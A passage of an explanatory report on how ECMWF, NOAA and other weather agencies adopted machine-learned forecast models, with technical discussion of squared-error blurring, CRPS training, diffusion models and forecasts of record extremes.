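Until the middle of 2023, ECMWF mainly checked whether the published results were real. Chantry's first questions included whether the centre could reproduce the scores, how much ERA5's later observations had helped, and whether the networks' winds were physically consistent with their pressure fields. ECMWF's independent test confirmed the published results. For tropical cyclones in 2018, ECMWF found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks as accurately as the IFS over the first five days. But in a two-day forecast of Cyclone Freddy in 2023, the network put the storm in the right place with winds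 that were much too weak.

The first AIFS predicted wind, temperature, humidity, geopotential and a few surface conditions, but not rain. By February 2025, AIFS Single also predicted rain, snowfall, cloud, soil moisture, runoff, sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres, which energy companies need. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) describes an extra layer at the end of the network that keeps these values physically possible. The layer prevents negative rainfall, keeps cloud cover between 0 and 100%, and makes snowfall a fraction of total precipitation. It improved the rain scores and reduced an earlier excess of light rain.

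Unlike a research network, an operational one can't miss a day. ECMWF (2025) uses "operational" to mean that a system is openly available and has support around the clock. AIFS ran four times a day for 16 months before it became operational.

Some released versions still had faults. In August 2025, ECMWF released a corrected version to fix a problem with precipitation forecasts (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The early versions also misrepresented the Hadley circulation, one of the atmosphere's largest, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 2 fixed this, but Clare and colleagues found that the more realistic circulation did not directly improve the scores. The early versions had therefore scored well despite a visible error in the circulation.

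**User trust.** ECMWF released AIFS early because, as Chantry put it, it wanted "as many eyes on forecasts as possible". Forecasters tried the networks on weather they knew well and discussed the results on social media. One persuasive case was the January 2025 snowstorm on the American Gulf Coast, which was expected about once a century and had few or no parallels in the training data. Pinnington and colleagues reported that AIFS forecast it accurately four days ahead, and took this as evidence that the network had learned some atmospheric physics. Chantry (2025), in *Machine learning as game changer in forecasting*, was more reserved. He said AIFS had predicted the storm's structure well but underestimated its intensity, and he still listed how to "build trust beyond experience" as an open question.

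These tasks overlapped, so it is impossible to say how many months each one added.

### Why the IFS still runs

Like the outside networks, AIFS depends on the physics-based system for its starting analyses and training data. ECMWF started producing the next reanalysis, ERA6, in March 2026 and expects to publish the first data in late 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

Chantry estimated that a forecast costs $90 with HRES and less than a cent with Pangu-Weather. The networks are cheap to run partly because ECMWF had already paid for their training data, ERA5. The computing for ERA5 cost about $7.4 million, about as much as 82,000 HRES forecasts.

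The IFS also does things that AIFS cannot yet do. It runs at 9 km resolution, compared with 31 km for AIFS ENS, simulates the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere, and provides a much wider range of products. ECMWF also wants it as a backup for unprecedented events, such as a volcanic eruption, whose effect on the weather a network might not represent.

The 2026 upgrade of the IFS showed how closely AIFS and the IFS depend on each other. The upgrade made the analysis more accurate, but when ECMWF started the old version of AIFS from the new analysis, AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

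Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, traced the problem to fine-tuning, a last round of training on recent operational analyses. Fine-tuning gives the best forecasts because it adapts a network to the analysis its forecasts start from. If that analysis changes, even for the better, the network no longer matches it. In a two-month test, AIFS, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, which had all been fine-tuned, did worse with the new analysis, while Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which had not, did about as well as before.

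ECMWF solved the problem by fine-tuning version 2 of AIFS on several months of trial data from the new system. The only remaining loss was a small one in Arctic temperatures, probably because the trial data included little winter sea ice. ECMWF could not fine-tune the outside networks this way and stopped running them in real time, three years after they had prompted it to build its own. It now expects most IFS upgrades to require a new version of AIFS.

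ECMWF said in 2026 that its objective was "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine its strengths with those of machine learning. That reasonably describes the present arrangement, which may not be permanent. In its 2025 history, ECMWF expected neural networks to become the default tool for most forecasting and thought a fully machine-learned system would probably cover the whole chain eventually, including data assimilation. Its experiments in forecasting directly from observations are a step in that direction.

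### Why ECMWF could catch up

ECMWF had no competitive network of its own when Huawei announced Pangu-Weather in November 2022, but it had AIFS eleven months later, mainly because other groups had published their work. The AIFS team could compare the designs of Keisler, NVIDIA, Huawei and DeepMind and choose the one that suited its grids. The companies had in turn trained their networks on ECMWF's freely available ERA5 data. ECMWF also openly shares Anemoi, the software behind AIFS, which it develops with national weather services.

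ECMWF also had staff with the right skills. It had run five machine learning courses for its employees in 2020 alone. Chantry had led a project to imitate one of the IFS's parameterisations with a neural network, and Baudouin Raoult, a co-author of the roadmap, joined the AIFS team. The team's colleagues knew how to build ensembles, score forecasts and deliver them on time, skills that most machine learning groups lack.

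Trials also took little time and money. The January 2024 version took about a week to train on 64 graphics processors, according to Lang (2024), so one set of processors could complete about 50 runs a year. At Chantry's prices, testing a network on a year of twice-daily forecasts would cost less than $8, compared with about $66,000 for HRES. The first AIFS used a coarse 1° grid partly because this greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

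ECMWF lost little by waiting. The IFS was still an excellent system, and the companies could not simply replace the centre because their networks needed its analysis to make live forecasts. Other groups took the risk and ECMWF got most of the benefit, which weakens the case for an early start. But ECMWF could not have known in 2021 that those groups would publish their methods. If the companies had kept their networks secret, ECMWF would have had to build on Keisler's paper and its own experiments, and would probably have taken longer to catch up.

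### The roadmap as forecast and as preparation

The roadmap can't receive a Brier score because Dueben and his co-authors gave no probabilities, but what they emphasized shows that they misjudged which kind of machine learning would matter most. Full neural-network forecasting was one of 25 projects and appeared in none of the milestones or the priorities for the next three years, yet it was operational four years after the roadmap.

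The roadmap may also have been too optimistic about the uses that looked easier. It planned for five applications in the operational workflow by the end of 2023. In June of that year, ECMWF announced its "first operational use of modern ML", a neural network that monitors observations. This suggests that ECMWF was behind schedule, but it is unclear which earlier uses the word "modern" excludes. A neural network for soil moisture was already in service when the roadmap came out.

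The roadmap was better as preparation than as a prediction. The planned training course began in 2022 and attracted far more applicants than it had places. An online course in 2023 drew more than 9,000 people from 159 countries. Florian Pappenberger, another co-author, oversaw the work to make AIFS operational and became Director-General in January 2026.

Much of the technical plan proved less relevant, because it dealt with running neural networks inside the IFS, which is written in Fortran, an older programming language. *AIFS* (2024) explains that AIFS is a separate program in Python, so it did not need this. The short appendix entry on neural-network forecasts proved useful, because the irregular grids it mentions became one of the reasons for choosing a graph network.

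The roadmap's effect is uncertain because we can't observe what ECMWF would have done without it. Keisler built a competitive network with no institution behind him, which shows that the research did not require a plan of this kind. The roadmap probably mattered more for turning a network into a service that runs several times a day. Its milestones for staff and hardware helped most, and they would have been useful whichever kind of machine learning succeeded.

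## How long other weather agencies took

ECMWF put its own network into daily operation 27 months after the Pangu-Weather preprint of November 2022. National weather services could read the same papers, but their budgets, data and legal duties differ. Comparing when each service adopted machine-learned forecasting gives some idea of which differences mattered.

### NOAA's experiments with GraphCast

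Like ECMWF, NOAA started with other groups' networks. Around October 2023, a team from NOAA and Colorado State University began building an archive of forecasts by FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. *Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction* (Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that most tests until then had covered only RMSE and ACC. Before NOAA could decide on operational use, meteorologists needed to see how the networks handled hurricanes, extremes and other specific kinds of weather. The team's website shows the networks' live forecasts beside those of the GFS and the IFS. The paper also asks whether networks with a 28 km grid and a few basic variables were worth making operational, or whether to wait for finer ones.

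NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center, which develops the GFS, built an experimental system on GraphCast. The system's public forecast archive goes back to 5 February 2024, according to openmeteo's *Exploring GraphCast* (2024). According to AWS's catalogue page for the data, *NOAA GraphCast Global Forecast System (GFS)*, the first version ran DeepMind's trained network with NOAA's own analysis as its starting point. For the second version, the centre fine-tuned the network to suit that analysis.

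*GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulties the NOAA team faced. NOAA's record of consistent analyses began only in March 2021, with the current version of the GFS. The team trained on the first 17 months, which contain about 2,100 starting states at six-hour intervals, while DeepMind had used about 57,000 from 39 years of ERA5. DeepMind had published the network without its training code, so the NOAA team wrote its own. It rented 32 graphics processors from Amazon for about four weeks, but at times could get only a quarter or half of them.

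Tabas and colleagues tested the network on 730 forecasts for 2023. Its Z500 error at day ten was about 10% below that of the GFS, but the GFS was better in the first two days. They suspected the early weakness came from training the network on chains of 14 steps, which favours accuracy late in the forecast over accuracy at the start. They also thought two years of data were probably too few for the network to adjust to a different kind of starting analysis.

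For temperature near the ground, the network did worse than the GFS for the first four to five days when scored against NOAA's analysis, but better than the GFS after the first day when scored against ERA5. Even after fine-tuning, it was still partly forecasting ERA5's version of the weather.

The centre ran this network live from 28 April 2024. From 11 September it also ran a second network, whose training had followed DeepMind's schedule of gradually longer forecast chains but used only NOAA's data for it.

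### The launch of December 2025

The next stage was Project EAGLE, run jointly by NOAA's research laboratories and the National Weather Service, which issues NOAA's forecasts and warnings. Frolov, Wang and colleagues describe it in *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances* as a way to test promising networks against NOAA's usual measures and move the best ones quickly towards operational use. Its first two demonstrations, a single forecast and an ensemble, began in May 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*.

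Both became operational on 17 December 2025, the date that ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) gives for the launch. A third system, which combines the new ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one, the GEFS, started on the same day. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reprints the announcement, in which NOAA reported the following:

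| System | Forecast | Strengths | Weaknesses | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | Single forecast, 16 days | Better than the GFS on many large-scale features; smaller errors in tropical cyclone tracks at longer lead times | Worse than the GFS on cyclone intensity | 0.3% of the GFS's |
| AIGEFS | 31-member ensemble | Skill lasts 18 to 24 hours longer than the GEFS's, or is "comparable" | Range of outcomes needs improvement | 9% of the GEFS's |
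| HGEFS | 62 members, half from AIGEFS and half from the GEFS | Better than either ensemble alone on most major measures | Cyclone intensity needs improvement | That of both ensembles together |

Both descriptions of AIGEFS come from the same announcement, but they can hardly both be true of the same score. At the usual rate of one day per decade, a gain of 18 to 24 hours equals seven to ten years of progress. The gain may apply only to certain variables, but NOAA did not name any. Two months earlier, the developers, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), had called the performance "comparable" in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. Yet NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the claim of an extra day. Until NOAA specifies which scores improved by that much, "comparable" is the safer reading.

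AIGEFS's members vary because they start from the same slightly different states as the GEFS's, and because each uses a version of the network that the developers saved at a different point in training. This method was quick to build because it needed no new kind of network. NOAA's admission about AIGEFS's range suggests that the method has a drawback compared with ECMWF's, which trains on the CRPS.

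The hybrid's success is easier to explain. Suppose two forecasts are equally good, with a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two forecasts each have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), their average has a typical error of 0.95σ, 5% less than either forecast alone. Doubling a single well-designed ensemble from 31 to 62 members would reduce the error of its mean by less than 1%. Most of HGEFS's advantage therefore probably comes from mixing two systems that make different mistakes, and HGEFS could beat both ensembles even if AIGEFS were no better than the GEFS. The benefit of mixing also gives NOAA a practical reason to keep the physical model.

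NOAA's statements also conflict on how well AIGFS forecasts the intensity of tropical cyclones. Wang and colleagues and the launch announcement both reported that it did worse than the GFS. NOAA's change log, however, describes the first version as "comparable" to the GFS on intensity, thanks partly to a new loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). That entry probably describes the second version, which went live on 27 July 2026, because the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists the loss function among that version's changes. For the upgrade, NOAA also fine-tuned the model on four years of its own analyses and shortened the training chains from 14 steps to 12.

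NOAA did not make the networks its main source of forecasts. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News at the launch that NOAA did not intend the networks to replace the physics-based models. NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* likewise describes AIGFS as a complement to the GFS.

### China, Germany, Britain and India

The China Meteorological Administration and Tsinghua University released a global network called Fengqing in June 2024. *Breakthrough progress and scientific value of artificial intelligence in weather forecasting* (Bi and Dai, 2025) reports that Fengqing has about 3 billion parameters, compared with 37 million for GraphCast, and that it was trained on 39 years of China's own reanalysis. It makes a 15-day forecast on a 25 km grid in three minutes. Unlike most of its competitors, it has a physical constraint, a training penalty for violating energy conservation.

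Bi and Dai place Fengqing among the world's leading networks. Dai is a deputy director of China's National Meteorological Center, so he knows the system well but is not a neutral judge of it. Writing in September 2025, the two mention its "operational deployment" but give no date for it.

At about the same time, China adopted a nowcasting network called Fenglei (NowcastNet in the research literature), which passed the administration's operational review in July 2024. It extended useful forecasts of heavy rain from one or two hours ahead to three. Nowcasting is a different task from Pangu-Weather's, so Fenglei doesn't belong in a comparison of lags, but it is relevant to whether a duty to warn slows adoption.

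Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), has a global neural network called AICON, named after its physical model, ICON. The August paper *AICON* (2026) describes the network as operational. Before the launch, DWD's forecasters compared it with other models almost daily, concentrating on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and Central Europe up to three days ahead. They judged its rain forecasts to be as good as ICON's, although it underestimated the peaks in a few extreme cases, as did other models.

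Keisler, DeepMind and NOAA all trained their networks on chains of steps, which improves forecasts for later days but tends to smooth the maps. DWD did not, because it wanted to keep small-scale detail, and it took the forecasters' opinions as support for this decision. Those opinions were judgements without numerical scores, so they are weaker evidence than a measured comparison.

The British Met Office has used machine learning in parts of its forecasting for some years. According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather*, it has also begun to evaluate AI models to supplement its existing methods. That puts it at an earlier stage than DWD, which has similar responsibilities.

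In mid-2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach them. The forecasts combined two networks that others had built, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with a long record of Indian rainfall. This was a pilot to help farmers decide when to plant, not a general weather service.

### The dates side by side

The table counts months from the Pangu-Weather preprint. "Primary use" means forecasters rely on the network first and treat the physical model as a supplement.

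| Agency | Experimental use | Months | Operational use | Months | Primary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Early 2023, outside networks | A few | February 2025 | 27 | No |
| NOAA | February 2024, GraphCast | 15 | December 2025 | 37 | No |
| China Meteorological Administration | June 2024, release of Fengqing | 19 | By September 2025 | At most 34 | Not known |
| DWD | Not known | – | By August 2026 | At most 45 | Not known |
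| Met Office | Evaluation under way | – | Not known | – | Not known |
| India's agriculture ministry | Mid-2025, monsoon pilot | About 31 | – | – | No |

The figures for China and Germany are upper limits because they come from the dates of articles describing systems already in service. DWD may well have been faster than NOAA. China may even have been ahead of ECMWF, if Fengqing went into service soon after its release.

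Still, these lags are short and close together. The four operational networks in the table entered service within at most 26 months of each other, counting from Fengqing's release, whereas 4D-Var took twelve years to spread from ECMWF to the US Naval Research Laboratory.

The two agencies with the best-documented dates also took nearly the same time once they had started. ECMWF took about two years to go from its first live runs of outside networks to an operational network of its own, and NOAA's modelling centre took 22 months. NOAA's network became operational ten months after ECMWF's almost entirely because NOAA started later, so the reasons for the gap lie more in 2023 than in 2024 or 2025.

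### What could explain the differences

Lack of money for computing is unlikely to have delayed NOAA. It is a far larger organization than ECMWF, and the training that Tabas and colleagues describe took about 21,500 processor-hours, which would cost about $108,000 at an assumed price of $5 an hour.

Staff were probably harder to find. Tallapragada (2025), in *Overview of Operational Modeling at NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center*, listed limited computing, people and expertise among the centre's main risks, along with competition between work on physical models and work on AI. The centre was moving its physical models to a common system, with a target of 80% by the 2027 fiscal year. ECMWF had faced the same choice in 2023 and gave priority to machine learning. A staff shortage fits NOAA's late start best, though NOAA has published nothing that shows how many people worked on neural networks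 in 2023.

A country's research output is a poor guide to how long its weather agency took. According to a survey published in Eos, China produced 27.5% of studies of AI for nowcasting and short-range forecasting from 2011 to 2022, the United States 22.7%, India about 8%, Germany about 6.5% and Britain about 5%. China's early release fits this order, but NOAA still trailed ECMWF even though the United States came second. Germany and Britain produced similar shares but seem to have reached different stages.

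A lack of training data did not prevent NOAA's launch. ECMWF and China, which both moved early, had long reanalyses of their own, but ERA5 is free, and NOAA could use a network already trained on it. NOAA lacked a long record of its own current analysis, which it needed for fine-tuning, and this made the early part of its forecasts worse. It still relies on European data. The newer version of its single-forecast network was trained on 45 years of ERA5 and then on four years of NOAA's analyses.

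There is less evidence on procurement. NOAA rented processors instead of buying them, but sometimes could not get enough. Its operational computers were a bigger obstacle. Tallapragada described adding new applications to them as "nearly impossible" and linked the problem to the difficulty of retiring old systems. The hardware may also explain why the operational AIGFS takes about 40 minutes to make a 16-day forecast, when the experimental network took under four on one graphics processor. These problems would have slowed the final steps, but they do not explain why NOAA's experiments started a year after ECMWF's.

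A legal duty to warn the public might make an agency cautious. ECMWF, which adopted a machine-learned model early, has no such duty because its member states' own services issue warnings. China is a counterexample. It approved Fenglei seven months before AIFS became operational, and Fenglei forecasts violent rainstorms a few hours ahead, which is close to issuing warnings. The duty is also less of a reason for caution when the physical model keeps running, because forecasters can still use its forecasts. The agency must still keep the new system running, and *NOAA's AI Transformation* (Redmon and Wang, 2025) gives the standard for NOAA as reliability above 99%.

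### Whether forecasters trusted the networks

Radford and colleagues argued that a better forecast has value only if forecasters trust it enough to use it. They wanted social scientists to find out whether the lack of physical equations in machine-learned models would deter forecasters from using them.

The main published evidence from the United States is *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024), which is based on structured interviews with 29 NWS forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. The forecasters were tentatively open to using AI, and calling a product AI did not put them off, but some worried that AI could replace them. Interviews with 29 people can reveal reasons and concerns, but not how common an opinion is among all NWS forecasters. Many of the interviews also took place before or soon after the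 networks beat the IFS, so they are better evidence of attitudes to AI in general than of attitudes to AIGFS.

Distrust on that scale does not seem to have delayed NOAA. DWD explicitly aimed to win forecasters over during its evaluation before launch, which must have taken some time, but the service has not said how much. NOAA also launched its systems without waiting for every form of public scrutiny. On 17 June 2026, six months after the launch, the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced two public websites with the systems' scores.

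The public is more sceptical. TechRadar reported that in a Met Office survey of 6,000 UK adults, 11% were "very confident" in machine-learned forecasts and 30% in traditional ones. An agency that depends on public confidence has some reason to take note. But most people never learn which model produced their forecast, and their answers reflect their opinion of AI in general more than their experience with its forecasts.

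### What open models changed

Open models help explain why all the lags were short, but not why they differed, because every agency got access to the same models at the same time. NOAA's first launch used GraphCast and none of ECMWF's software. NOAA moved development to ECMWF's Anemoi only later. China relied on its own design and data, but open networks were essential to India's pilot, which used two of them almost unchanged.

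India's pilot needed to predict only the date of the monsoon's arrival, and could combine existing forecasts with local rainfall records. Free software shortens the work for a national service like NOAA's, but the service still has to supply many variables several times a day and fit the network to its own analysis.

### Target dates

On 9 September 2025, Redmon and Wang said that NOAA would implement the single forecast and the ensemble "later this calendar year", and NOAA did so two weeks before the year ended. This is a much easier test than ECMWF's 2023 promise of an operational ensemble within two years, because NOAA's demonstrations had already been running for four months. The Chinese, German and British services are not known to have set public targets of this kind.

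Redmon and Wang also described a new way of putting models into service, which NOAA was trying out on EAGLE. Developers work more closely with operations staff and release improvements when they are ready, instead of holding each release for a fixed package of scientific changes, as under the old method.

NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS, gives an idea of the old pace of upgrades. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Changes to Product Timeliness* (2020) described that year's GEFS upgrade as the first in five years. Tallapragada's schedule put the next full version in the first quarter of 2027, more than six years later. AIGFS, by contrast, received its first upgrade after seven months.

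## Two objections raised in 2023: blurred forecasts and record extremes

Once the networks had beaten the IFS on average error, critics turned to extreme weather. Meteorologists noticed in 2023 that the forecasts looked blurred and made severe storms too weak. They also asked whether a network trained on past weather could forecast anything more extreme than its training data. Either fault would make a network underestimate a severe event, so one underestimated storm doesn't show which fault caused the error. A new training objective can fix blurring, but a network that can't forecast anything beyond past extremes needs other data or some built-in physics.

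### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose that a storm will hit either town A or town B in three days, and that today's weather gives no reason to prefer one. The wind will reach 40 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other (the numbers are invented). Three forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Wind at A | Wind at B | Mean squared error if A is hit | Mean squared error if B is hit | Average |
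|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm at A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 900 | 450 |
| No storm | 10 | 10 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| The average of both outcomes | 25 | 25 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

If the storm hits B, the forecast of a storm at A is penalised twice, once for the wind it wrongly predicted at A and again for the wind it missed at B. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of a realistic storm in the wrong place therefore scores worse than a forecast of no storm. A forecast of 25 metres per second in both towns gets the best average score, even though it is certain to be wrong and gives neither town a proper warning.

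The same holds for any uncertain quantity $X$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$E\big[(f-X)^2\big]=(f-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when $f$ equals the mean. A network that minimizes squared error therefore learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Minimizing absolute error doesn't help, because the best forecast is then the median. With three towns equally at risk, the median wind in each is 10, so the storm disappears from the forecast.

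Blurring gets worse with lead time because the storm's possible positions spread out. Six hours ahead, they are close enough together that their average still looks like a storm, but several days ahead they are too far apart for that. Training on long chains of forecast steps adds to the blurring, because the network then minimizes its error at those longer lead times too.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) showed this blurring in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in 2019. One day ahead, GraphCast's humidity map was about as blurry as the average of 50 forecasts, and 15 days ahead it was blurrier still. Averaging also weakens the wind. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the average is no wind. GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average.

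ECMWF had already found that smoothing explained little of Pangu-Weather's Z500 score, so the objection was more about whether the forecasts were useful for warnings than whether the scores were real. In June 2023, ECMWF staff wrote that the networks could predict extreme events but sometimes made them less intense than the IFS did. They called this "not a fundamental problem with ML models" and attributed it to training on RMSE. They suggested generative models, the kind that produces artificial images, as one remedy.

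A year earlier, Pathak and colleagues had offered a different explanation for why their network, FourCastNet, missed part of the sudden fall in pressure as Hurricane Michael strengthened in 2018. They suspected that it lacked information about processes such as convection and radiation, and expected finer training data to help.

### A score for the whole range of outcomes

An honest forecast for the two towns gives each an even chance of being hit. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards such a forecast. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the wind will be at most $z$, and let $y$ be the wind that occurs. Then

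$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the wind was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that the integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, in practice two ensemble members. The score is the members' average distance from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is the absolute error.

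Suppose half of the members put the wind at A at 40 and half at 10. Whatever happens, they are off by 15 on average, and two randomly chosen members differ by 15 on average. The CRPS is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, while each of the three single forecasts in the table has an average absolute error of 15. An ensemble that misstated the odds by giving A an 80% chance would have a worse average score, 10.2. Statisticians call a score "proper" if honest probabilities give the best result in the long run.

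The CRPS is usually calculated separately for each place, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts for different places are consistent with each other. An ensemble in which half the members have a storm in both towns and half have no storm in either would also score 7.5, although the storm can hit only one of them. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that good scores at each location do not guarantee realistic weather maps.

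### Diffusion and training on the CRPS

GenCast avoids averaging by using diffusion to produce one possible future at a time. To forecast the next 12 hours, it starts with random noise covering the globe. A neural network repeatedly refines the noise, guided by the present weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather. GenCast adds this change to the present state to get the next one, and repeats the process with new noise for a total of 30 steps to make a 15-day forecast.

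In the example of the two towns, the noise might tip an early version of the map towards a storm at A. Later refinements would sharpen that storm instead of averaging it with one at B. Another run with different noise could put the storm at B. Price and colleagues only needed to train GenCast on one step at a time. A 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's processors, and many forecasts can run in parallel.

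The other remedy is to train directly on the CRPS. The developers run the network several times from the same starting state with different random inputs, then adjust it to reduce the CRPS of this small ensemble. The CRPS rewards differences between the runs, and that reward disappears if they all drift towards the average. Each step of the forecast needs one pass through the network, instead of the many refinements that diffusion needs. For AIFS ENS, ECMWF found that this method was more accurate than diffusion and used less computation.

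Google also switched from diffusion in GenCast to the CRPS in WeatherNext 2, whose research name is FGN. The title of the paper that introduced it, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), refers to the blind spot. A "marginal" is the forecast for one variable at one place, and the paper claims that training on marginals can still produce realistic combinations. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found support for this in tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* After they removed the bias in each variable, WeatherNext 2 reproduced the relationship between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure, although its training never scored the two together.

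### Results against ECMWF's ensemble

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on 2019, a year outside its training data, across 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. They also made an ensemble from GraphCast by slightly changing its starting states, which shows how well an ensemble can perform without a new training objective. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, later compared forecasts of temperatures near the ground over land in 2022, including forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

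| Forecast | Training objective | Test | Result against ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast with altered starting states | Squared error | 2019, 1,320 targets | Better CRPS on 27% |
| GenCast | Diffusion | 2019, 1,320 targets | Significantly better CRPS on 97.4% |
| GenCast, operational version | Diffusion | Land temperature 2022, three days ahead | CRPS 17% lower |
| WeatherNext 2 | CRPS | Land temperature 2022, three days ahead | CRPS 25% lower |
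| ECMWF's ensemble, statistically corrected | – | Land temperature 2022, three days ahead | CRPS 14% lower |

The jump from 27% to 97.4% is good evidence that the training objective mattered, because GraphCast and GenCast came from the same company and learned from the same reanalysis, although their designs also differ. The gain also matters for warnings. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 5%. Price and colleagues calculated that, for very rare heat one day ahead, GenCast's probabilities were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's ensemble to someone facing that choice.

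The 2019 test had some weaknesses. Price and colleagues scored GenCast against ERA5 but ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis. The ensemble also ran on an 18 km grid, which ECMWF refined to 9 km in 2023. In the 2022 results, a simple correction to ECMWF's ensemble improved on the raw ensemble's average temperature scores by nearly as much as GenCast did. Most weather services make similar corrections, so the networks' practical lead is smaller than the comparison with the raw ensemble suggests.

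Neither remedy has fully solved the problem of weak cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues scored forecasts of 41 tropical cyclones from 2025 by how much probability they assigned to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90% of the storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. But both networks underestimated the strongest winds in the first days of the forecast, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

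Both networks may underestimate cyclone winds because they learned from ERA5, which underestimates them too. This is a better explanation than blurring from squared error, which is unlikely because the networks do not predict an average. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports it by describing a 2026 network whose training data also included a database of historical cyclones. That network makes state-of-the-art intensity forecasts from similarly coarse atmospheric data.

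### Withholding the strongest cyclones

The objection about unprecedented weather is that nothing in a network's training determines how it behaves beyond the examples it learned to fit. A physical model applies the same equations at 45 °C as at 35 °C. But if the temperature at some place never passed 40 °C in the training data, a network whose forecasts level off at 40 °C fits those data as well as one whose forecasts can go higher.

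However, the same network forecasts the weather everywhere, and a temperature that would be a record in London is ordinary in Madrid. The network might therefore be able to use what it learned in one place to forecast a record in another.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling what a network could learn from. "Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but missing from the record. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015:

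| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All maps with tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5 removed, also a quarter | Failed to reach Category 5 |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the western Pacific | Much better in that region than with none anywhere |
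| Strong cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Much better in that region than with none anywhere |

For each version they trained five networks, 25 in all, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023. The networks trained without strong cyclones had learned only from tropical pressures above 988 hPa, and their forecasts barely fell below 980 hPa. A Category 5 cyclone in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They scored as well as the others on global weather, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

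Randomly removing a quarter of the data served as a control, showing that the lack of strong cyclones caused the failure, not the smaller amount of data. The networks had also seen many equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms work differently and did not help. Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, the networks that had never seen a strong cyclone in that region did about as well as those trained on all the data.

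A real event provides similar evidence. Averaged over an area 100 km across, rainfall in Dubai reached 60 mm in 12 hours in April 2024, nearly twice the region's maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm well.

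The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain. Sun and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned from those storms, and found no evidence that the networks could extrapolate from weaker ones. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have been a stricter test, but it was too expensive.

### The comparison on record heat, cold and wind

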